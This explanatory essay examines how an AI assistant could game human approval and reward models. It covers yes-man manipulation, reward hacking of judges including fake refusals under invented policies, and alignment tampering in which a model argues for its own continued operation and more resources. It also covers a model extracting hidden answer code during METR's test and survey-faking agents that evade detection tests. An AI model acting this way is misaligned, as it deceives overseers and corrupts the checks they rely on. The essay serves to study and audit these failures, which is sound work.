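Turning the panel into yes-men may also take less effort than pleasing people as they are. Suppose an honest report takes the assistant 4 units of effort, a report that would satisfy yes-men takes 0.5, and turning the panel into yes-men takes 30. The assistant then saves 3.5 units on each report, so it has saved effort overall by the ninth. Drawing a new panel each year forces it to start again, but it still saves effort if each panel votes on 100 reports. It would lose only if each panel voted on eight reports or fewer.

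None of the experiments above produced yes-men. The closest case is Williams and colleagues' model, which advised simulated users who were unsure about taking a harmful step. Those who took the step enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to encourage it. The model was changing simulated users' lives to improve its later ratings, but the researchers themselves call that setup unrealistic. Opinions drifted back in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which suggests that one short conversation won't create a lasting yes-man, though an assistant that members consult every week for a year has far more opportunity to create one.

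Yes-men would approve again in a second vote, even with all the facts, so that vote wouldn't expose them. The institute could instead slip in old reports that an earlier panel rejected for good reasons. If the current panel approves them, its standards have probably fallen, although this alone wouldn't show that the assistant lowered them.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is that approval rises but independently checked quality does not. The institute's approval rate rose from 60% to 75%, so it could ask outside reviewers to check 50 reports from each year. The reviewers should work from the laboratory records, without a tight deadline, and reach a verdict before they read the assistant's account. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer's quick spot checks may not be enough, because a report that misleads evaluators can also mislead the developer.

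If the reviewers find 30 sound reports out of 50 in each year, that is a reason to worry, but not proof, because with samples this small the true share in either year could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The institute should also check what share of the unsound reports the panel approved each year. If that share has risen sharply, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the panel has become easier to fool, even if the average quality of the work hasn't changed.

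Gains that come from only a few approvers are another warning sign, and an average can hide them. If 2% of users can be manipulated and their approval rises from 20% to 90%, overall approval rises by only 1.4 points. On a panel of nine, one person can matter much more. If the panel gave 15 more approvals this year than last, all 15 might be five-to-four votes in which the same member switched sides.

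She may have a good reason, such as new research into her own illness. To investigate, the institute can pose as two invented members who differ only in how much they depend on the assistant, and ask it the same questions as each. If the assistant mentions a failed experiment only to the less dependent member, the institute has good reason to suspect that it is targeting members who are easy to influence.

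## Checking whether a trained judge can be satisfied without satisfying people

The nine patients vote on about 100 reports a year, but training a language model takes far more verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers to score at each step, or about 1.2 million in all. The whole training run took five days, but a person who spent one minute on each answer would need about ten working years.

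The institute has promised that no model will replace the panel's vote, but its developers will probably need a stand-in for the panel while they train the assistant. Most of the "human approval" that language models receive in training today comes from software that predicts what people would approve of.

This software, a trained judge, comes in two main forms. A reward model gives each answer a number. A language model acting as a judge reads the answer alongside written instructions or a list of criteria (a rubric) and gives it a mark. With either, the assistant may find ways to satisfy the judge without satisfying the patients.

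### What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model usually learns by reducing the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons in the 1950s:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer a person preferred, y_l is the answer the person rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The usual RLHF formula for the chance that the person prefers y_w is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is y_w's score minus y_l's. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. It is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred answer scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

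The formula uses only which answer won, not why people chose it. If the winning answers tend to be longer, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher, even if people chose those answers for their accuracy.

The formula also covers only the answers that people compared. Training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, which may be unlike any of those compared. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference in a reward model's accuracy between these two sets of answers. The director's figure of 19 correct verdicts out of 20 comes only from past reports, so it doesn't measure this gap.

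### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Some errors in a judge's scores do little harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the answers correctly. Random noise makes the winning answers look better than they are, but under simple assumptions the answers still improve as their scores rise. The dangerous errors are biases that the assistant can exploit, such as extra points for length or flattery, because training can then raise the score without improving the work.

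In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a trained judge's scores can diverge from the judgments it was trained on. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices between answers, then used the small models' scores to train a language model or to pick the best of many answers. At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and fell.

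For picking the best of n answers, they found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more than that would make the results worse.

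More comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks a loss. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a much larger reward model as the gold standard, and the predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. (A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well.) If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

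The institute therefore can't expect to solve the problem by collecting more votes, and would do better to train less hard against the votes it has. But neither study used human preferences as its gold standard, and Aouad and colleagues list that test as future work. Developers also can't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar peak and decline in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

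### Alignment tampering

A model in training can also help create the judge's biases. Suppose the assistant's best reports happen to recommend one equipment supplier, and its careless reports don't. The patients vote honestly, approving the good reports because the research is good. A reward model trained on their votes may still give points for naming the supplier, and further training then puts the supplier's name into every report, though nobody asked for that.

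*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this in an experiment. RLHF usually compares the model's own answers, so the model influences what the reward model can learn. To tie quality to a keyword, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways, with roughly equal chances. It wrote either a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a harmful one that didn't. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stood in for human annotators and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a comparison.

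The researchers then optimised the model's answers in three ways. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the model on the reward model's scores. They used DPO to train it directly on the comparisons. With best-of-16 sampling, they left the model unchanged and kept the highest-scoring of 16 answers. They also varied the set-up to find out what the effect depends on.

| Test | Share of answers with the keyword, before → after |
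|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | 19.4% → 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% → 60% |
| Best of 16, no trigger phrase in the model's training | 45.4% → 97.2% |
| Best of 16, keyword answers only slightly better | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Best of 16, both kinds of answer equally good | No increase |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, using tampered comparisons | 10.0% → 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, using tampered comparisons | 11.0% → 15.0% |

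When GPT-4.1, the annotator, compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the version with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of such pairs.

People's choices showed the same pattern. Twenty participants each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the usable cases, the best answer contained the keyword and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. The training runs used GPT-4.1's rankings, so the survey only checked the labels.

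Nine other biases grew under best-of-N sampling. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. In the last three, the model argued for its own continued operation, asked for more resources or sought to improve its own reasoning. An assistant that picked up these last three would be gathering support for itself through honest approval of its other work.

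Using outside reward models didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four that do well on a public benchmark and weren't trained on the tampered comparisons. When two answers had similar content, these reward models usually scored the one without "AI" higher. But the keyword still spread when they were used to choose among the tampering model's own answers, because the good answers were the ones that contained it.

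Even with little contamination, the keyword spread about as much under best-of-N sampling as it did with the original tampered data. Only 5% of the comparisons had an answer with the keyword beating one without it, and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

The fixes they tried had drawbacks. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but the answers then improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist such biases limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers under PPO, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. The model trained with a third design beat the original more than 90% of the time but used the keyword in every answer. A detector that looked for answers falling into two distinct groups gave more false alarms than correct ones.

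The researchers built the tampering model on purpose, so the study shows a weakness in RLHF but doesn't show that models tend to exploit it. They say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. The poor answers in the main tests were also extremely poor, since they told users to do harmful things. The test with a slight difference in quality is more worrying for the institute, because quality in real reports could easily be linked that weakly to some irrelevant habit.

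### High scores for text that says nothing

The tampering model at least gave good answers, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above careful replies. They trained a language model to search for such text, using only the scores as feedback. One reward model, which had ranked first on a public benchmark, scored 97.6% of the results from one version of the search, and all 800 from another, above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. A second reward model did little better.

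Random gibberish scored badly, so these reward models don't simply favour strange text. The search had to find particular patterns, and before training only about 1% of its attempts succeeded. A good rank on a benchmark of ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a capable system searches for mistakes.

This is pure counterfeiting, because the text scores highly but no person would approve of it. It is easy to catch, since anybody who looks at the output will notice. The search was also free to leave ordinary language, whereas developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original way of writing. The institute should worry more about mistakes that look like good reports.

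### Language models as judges

Judges that read and reason about an answer might seem harder to fool, and they can agree closely with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work that found over 80% agreement on general chat tasks. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge picked the same answer as people in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But those pairs were easy to tell apart, since people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

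The figures are lower on hard cases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two language models judged whether AI agents had cheated and agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. On 23 cases where both models gave the same verdict, a person agreed with them 18 times (78%). The researchers chose those cases for their difficulty, so this is not an estimate of overall accuracy, but it shows that two judges can share a mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that language models agree with one another more than they agree with people.

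In all these tests, nobody had optimised the answers against the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens during training. A judge marked medical and scientific answers against rubrics, and a panel of three stronger models checked its marks. The researchers counted how often all three panel models rejected credit that the judge had newly given on a criterion since the last check.

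With a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge typically gave full credit when an answer covered only part of a criterion, or inferred a claim the answer never made. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the stronger judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers often use weaker ones.

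On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the cheap judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The cheap judge's scores didn't reflect this decline and kept rising almost to the end of training.

A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

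Liu and colleagues treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When models were trained against judges that gave a mark straight away, their gold scores rose and then fell, as usual. Models trained against judges that reasoned first got very high gold scores. When the researchers read these models' answers, they found that the models were refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

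The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark called Arena-Hard. A small Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above far more capable models, though a user who had asked for a story would have rated its output lower than the judge did.

Developers often check one judge with a stronger one, but here the fake refusals satisfied the judge used in training, the gold standard and an outside benchmark. Using several judges can help, depending on how developers combine them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average of judges did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and leaving out answers on which judges disagreed strongly, did better.

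### How cheating spoils a measurement

An assistant that fools its scorer also leaves developers unsure what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

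The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

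The institute could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the trained judge approves 90 of the assistant's 100 reports, and an audit finds that the assistant fooled the judge in 30 of those cases. The assistant's success rate is 60% if the institute counts the 30 as failures, 86% if it discards them and 90% if it counts them as successes. The institute should choose a rule before the audit, or somebody will be tempted to pick the figure they like. It also needs the audit, because without it the institute can calculate only the 90% figure.

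### Re-scoring a sample with new people

The basic check is to have people re-score a random sample of the assistant's work and compare their verdicts with the judge's. These people should never have seen the system's outputs before, because regular readers may have grown used to its habits, and because the assistant trained against a model of the panel and may have learned what works on those nine patients in particular.

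The institute could do it like this:

1. Draw 200 reports at random from those the assistant wrote before training against the judge, and 200 from those it wrote afterwards.
2. Recruit patients who have never read the assistant's work and whose votes did not train the judge.
3. Give them the laboratory records and enough time. Hide the judge's scores, the dates of the reports and the other raters' verdicts.
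4. Have two people rate each report independently, so that the institute knows how often people disagree with each other.
5. Compare the change in the judge's approval rate with the change in theirs.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) shows why a second rater is useful. Two of its authors scored 48 answers without seeing the judge's marks. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other 97.9% of the time, but the judge's score was that close to their average only 68.8% of the time. With only one rater, the judge's disagreement with people could easily be blamed on the difficulty of the questions.

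Suppose the judge's approval rate rises from 60% before training to 90% afterwards, while the new raters' rate rises from 58% to 62%. With samples of 200, the true change in people's approval could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14. Even a 14-point rise is less than half of the judge's 30-point rise, so most of the apparent improvement would be in pleasing the judge.

A random sample can miss rare failures. If 1% of reports exploit some flaw in the judge, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The institute should therefore also read the reports with the highest scores, where such failures are most likely to turn up.

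The comparison can also miss alignment tampering, because people may prefer the biased reports. In the keyword tests, the keyword's frequency and the answers' win rate both rose. The raters should note anything that keeps appearing without a good reason, such as a supplier's name. The institute can then write pairs of reports that differ only in that feature and check which the judge scores higher.

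Human audits are slow, so developers may want a faster check to run between them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) re-scores answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family and tracks whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows. A growing gap is a good reason to stop training and have people check the answers. The lack of one is weaker evidence that the training judge is working, because the fake refusals fooled a stronger judge too.

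If the audit finds a problem, the institute can retrain the judge on the new verdicts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. Retraining also means the institute needs new raters for the next audit, because the previous raters' agreement with a judge trained on their verdicts is no longer independent evidence. The new raters must rate the reports themselves, since a rater who pastes them into a chatbot gives the institute another model's verdict instead of a person's.

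## Checking whether data and ratings really come from people

Suppose the institute recruits its new raters through an online survey platform and pays each $1.50 for a short questionnaire. It also buys diary entries from patients at home. Anyone who hands the work to a chatbot gets the same money for less effort, and the institute receives an answer from a real account whose owner never thought about the question.

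That answer is counterfeit because no person supplied the judgment or the facts. In most known cases, the forgers are people using AI to save time or earn money, rather than AIs acting for themselves. Their fakes still show how easy it is to make a passable imitation and how often people notice them. An assistant that wanted diary entries could use the same tools.

### An AI that takes surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys by itself. Each run starts with an invented person, who is assigned an age, sex, race, education, income and home state. One part of the program reads the questions, including any pictures and sound. OpenAI's o4-mini model then chooses answers that suit the invented person and are consistent with earlier answers. The first part enters these answers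 with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The model's instructions are about 500 words long and contain no advice on particular questions.

Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to expose careless people and simple bots. The program answered each check as 300 invented people and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid its abilities by declining 97.7% of the time when asked for something easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the part that imitates typing, so the 99.8% describes the program's answers and not its behaviour on a live page.

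Faking a completed survey cost about 5 cents, and the typical payment was $1.50. A thousand surveys would bring in $1,500 and cost $50 to run, leaving $1,450, or about 97% of the income. A person paid $15 an hour would have to work 100 hours to earn $1,500 honestly. In the earn-or-fake inequality, f is much smaller than e. If the platform's only penalty is to withhold payment for the fakes it catches, it has to catch about 97% of them before the forger stops making money.

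The $50 leaves out the cost of getting accounts, and getting them may be the harder part. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood gave his program a link to a survey, whereas a real forger would have to maintain an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it, but their objection is fair, and Westwood himself notes that a forger would need accounts and would have to be selected for the survey.

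For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) asked outside experts to build AI agents that could get through a survey containing 12 detection tests. Six agents came from experts who knew nothing about the tests, and all six were caught every time. The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew all of them and could practise on them. However, the designer did not try to beat one of the tests, which would have meant breaking web browsers' terms of use. The agent cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so its operator would lose $5,230 on a thousand surveys.

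For now, this cost should deter people who fake surveys for money. If AI prices fall 10-fold in a year, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the same agent would cost 62 cents and turn a profit. The cost matters much less to a forger who wants something other than the fee. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls taken just before the 2024 US election. At $6.23 each, 52 would cost about $324. An assistant that seeks diary entries or ratings for their own sake doesn't have to break even in dollars either.

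### How much of the supply is fake

Researchers first measured the problem among crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a detector on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, and it classified 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger study run on Prolific the following month, estimated the share at about a third.

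Recent figures vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what people typed, copied and pasted while answering a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected anyone who copied the questions and pasted text in, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. Zhang and colleagues counted respondents who failed any of their five most effective tests. Prolific funded a third study, which used the company's own detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that study in April 2026.

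| Study | What it looked for | Prolific | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People using AI for written answers | 8% | 84% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI agents taking the whole survey | 6% | 41% | 9% to 20% on five other platforms |
| Prolific's study, from Retraction Watch | AI agents taking the whole survey | – | 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph but ticks the boxes herself may pass a test for agents. Some suspicious responses also don't come from modern AI. Andrew Gordon, who led Prolific's study, told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood declined to join that study and objects that outsiders can't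 test Prolific's detector. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes earlier "bots" that turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money.

Still, both studies that compared the two platforms found far more suspicious answers on MTurk, so the choice of supplier matters. (MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.) Some expert volunteers use AI too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers who let AI write their answers, and nine of the researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

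### Reviews and votes

Scientists also supply judgment when they review one another's papers. In late 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of some wordy reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the rest. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), the detection company Pangram scanned all 75,800 reviews and classed 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. Pangram also ran the detector on reviews from 2022 and found no human review misclassified as fully AI-generated.

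*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with a rival on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that AI had polished. The rival's figures were 5% and 61%. Nobody can say which is right, because nobody knows how the reviewers worked. The results differ mostly because the detectors draw the line between AI polishing and AI writing in different places, and a buyer has to decide where that line is before counting fakes.

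User votes, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank AI models, are a simpler target. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that fewer than 1,000 votes would move a model one place. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places took 381 votes, while the same rise took 3,127 for the fifth-placed model, largely because popular models already have more votes to outweigh.

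A forger can't choose which models appear in a comparison. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) put the chance that a target model appears at about 1%, so a forger might need about 38,000 comparisons to cast 381 votes on it. But the site calculates all the scores together, and the study showed that votes between two other models can also shift the target's rank. A forger can therefore use every comparison. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that 10,000 well-chosen votes, about a tenth of the total, could raise some models by up to 20 places.

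These figures estimate what an attack could achieve and don't show that anyone has carried one out. Developers also train models on such votes, as Wen and colleagues did with one of their reward models, so a forged vote could end up in a model's training data as well as in a ranking.

### Whether a fake matters to the buyer

Machine-written text passed off as human is sometimes better than the human text. In the 2023 Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their detector classed as machine-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, while those it classed as human kept 31%. A doctor who wanted a good summary would prefer the machine-written one. But the task came from an experiment on how people lose information when they retell it, and a better summary was useless for that purpose. The machine-written summaries were also much more similar to each other.

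Fakes can also change the findings. When Xu and Malkin asked what drone operators should do with people's data, about 30% of the apparently human answers were to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. Westwood's program was a worse problem because it usually inferred what the researcher hoped to find. In an experiment on whether Americans would rather attack a dictatorship than a democracy, 50% of human respondents had supported a strike on the dictatorship and 41% on the democracy. Among the program's invented respondents, the figures were 57% and 23%. A researcher who expected a gap would have welcomed that result and had little reason to look for fakes.

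Peer reviews are a milder example. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews. If you take one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the human scores rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time and the AI scores about 71%. Combining the human and AI reviews gives 88%, so the AI reviews may have added useful information. These percentages don't quite measure quality, because the people who decided which papers to accept had read the reviews.

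A buyer who wants data to train another AI also has to worry that AI-generated data could make that AI worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output, the models got steadily worse. Rare events disappeared first, and eventually the text turned to nonsense, a decline they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When Gerstgrasser's team kept the human data and added each model's output to it, the errors stayed within a limit.

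A small calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose the institute estimates patients' average pain score from a batch of real diaries, with an expected squared error of 1. A model then writes a new batch of the same size centred on that estimate, the institute makes a new estimate, and so on up to ten batches.

| Data behind the tenth estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the newest machine-written batch | 10 |
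| One real batch and nine machine-written ones | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55 |
| The one real batch alone | 1 |
| Ten real batches | 0.1 |

In the second row, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many batches the model writes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for a simple statistical model. So keeping the real data prevents collapse, but adding the nine machine-written batches still raises the expected error by about 55%, while nine more real batches would have cut it by 90%.

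The dispute has since shifted to training on mixtures of real and synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues answered that researchers use "collapse" to mean several different things, and that the most alarming predictions assume developers will discard real data. Neither side recommends training each model only on the last one's raw output. It is still unclear how much harm a sensible mixture does, but this probably depends on whether anything outside the model checks the synthetic part. A model can learn something new from a machine-written proof that a reliable program has verified, but it can't learn how a patient slept from a pain diary that a machine wrote.

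If synthetic text is good enough to learn from, an AI that wants human writing only for training will stop buying it once it can generate its own. Facts about particular people are more likely to keep their value, because they have no other source. But they work as payment only for an AI that needs them to be true. Unless somebody checks, an AI paid per diary entry gains as much from an invented patient's entry as from a real one's.

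### Detectors, records, supervision and planted questions

Detectors are the cheapest check, but their results are hard to interpret when fakes are rare. Zhang and colleagues also gave their survey to 211 people in person. The five best tests flagged every commercial AI agent working from ordinary instructions and 2.4% of the people. If the institute used those tests on 1,000 respondents, and they caught every agent, it could expect roughly this:

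| Respondents who are really AI agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged respondent is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 24 | 30% |
| 5% | 50 | 23 | 69% |
| 40% | 400 | 14 | 97% |

On a good platform, then, most of the people the institute refuses to pay might be honest. Zhang and colleagues flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, which was not clearly different from the 2.4% they flagged in person, so few or none of the flagged Prolific respondents may have been agents.

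Detectors that look only at the text do worse. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that they could recognise answers written entirely by AI, could partly recognise human answers that AI had revised, and did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey. Comparing all of one respondent's answers raised the average score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers' own rules of thumb are also unreliable. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use among their workers, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users typically took longer than everyone else, about ten minutes compared with about six, though that difference could be due to chance.

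The institute could instead keep provenance records, which show how an answer was produced. Keystroke logs are the most common kind. Typing patterns were the best single test in Zhang and colleagues' study, where they flagged all the ordinary agents and none of the 211 people. But an agent built by an expert who knew the tests typed convincingly enough to pass. People can also beat the logs by reading a chatbot's answer off a phone and typing it in. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, about 14% of responses arrived with no keystroke data, which suggests that those respondents had tampered with the recording script. Another 29% or so were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Proof of identity doesn't solve the problem, and a personhood credential (proof that an account belongs to a real person) wouldn't either, because a verified person can still let a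 machine answer.

Supervised collection prevents most of these problems. A patient can't easily consult a chatbot while a nurse sits with her, but she can still lie, and she may be less frank with the nurse in the room. Supervision costs far more per answer, reaches fewer people and can't cover diary entries that patients write at home at night. The institute also has to trust the nurse not to make up entries.

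Planted questions work by giving people and machines different things to react to. A survey can carry an instruction in transparent text, which a person won't see but an agent will read and may obey. Ordinary questions can help too. Xu and Malkin asked survey respondents whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other 153 respondents did. Such questions fail once forgers know about them, so the institute would have to keep changing them. Each new question also needs a trial on real people, because they may fail it too. Zhang and colleagues had to drop several tests that more than 16% of their human respondents failed.

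Asking people not to use AI helps a little. In the 2023 Prolific study, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is less useful, because only 11 of the 31 workers the strictest checks caught admitted it.

Supervision is the most trustworthy check but also the most expensive, so the institute could use it on a sample. It might invite 50 randomly chosen diary writers to write one entry each at the clinic, and compare those entries with their entries from home. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median of 31 words, and the other answers had a median of 12. One patient who writes three times as much at home may just have more time there. If most of the 50 write that much more at home, and their home entries also sound alike, the institute should stop counting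 those entries as human until it finds out why.

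## Checking whether public support and consent are real

A diary entry is genuine if it describes the patient's own day. Consent is harder to check because it changes what other people are allowed to do. A town that agrees to host a drug trial gives the institute permission to run it there.

Suppose the institute gives its assistant a credit whenever a town council agrees to host a trial after hearing from residents. In a town with 20,000 adults, the council receives 2,000 letters in favour and votes yes, so the assistant gets its credit. The vote is real, but nobody has checked who wrote the letters.

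### Three meanings of legitimacy

"Legitimacy" can mean that others believe you have public support, that you really have it, or that you are entitled to act. A candidate who hires a cheering crowd only appears to have support. A popular general who seizes the town hall has support but is not entitled to govern. An elected mayor whose policies have become unpopular is still entitled to sign the budget.

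| Meaning | What it would be in the town | What forged letters do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of support | The council thinks residents want the trial | Create it |
| Support | Most residents want the trial | Nothing at first, though residents may follow what looks like a majority |
| Entitlement | The people with the right to decide have agreed, freely and knowing what they agreed to | Nothing, though the decision may stand until somebody overturns it |

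An AI can fake public support without asking a single resident. Faked support doesn't entitle it to anything, but a decision based on forged letters has the same practical effects as a proper one until somebody exposes the fraud. For example, if a court cancelled permission for a drug a year later, patients would already have taken it.

In American rulemaking, public support doesn't entitle anyone to the outcome they want. Federal agencies usually invite public comments before they change a rule. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and gives more weight to the arguments in them. In Coyne's terms, the comments are evidence and carry no authority, so an agency can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose. But Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle such comments in government jobs,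 add that high counts attract attention and can serve as a rough measure of opinion. Forgers therefore have a reason to inflate the counts.

### Millions of comments from a few senders

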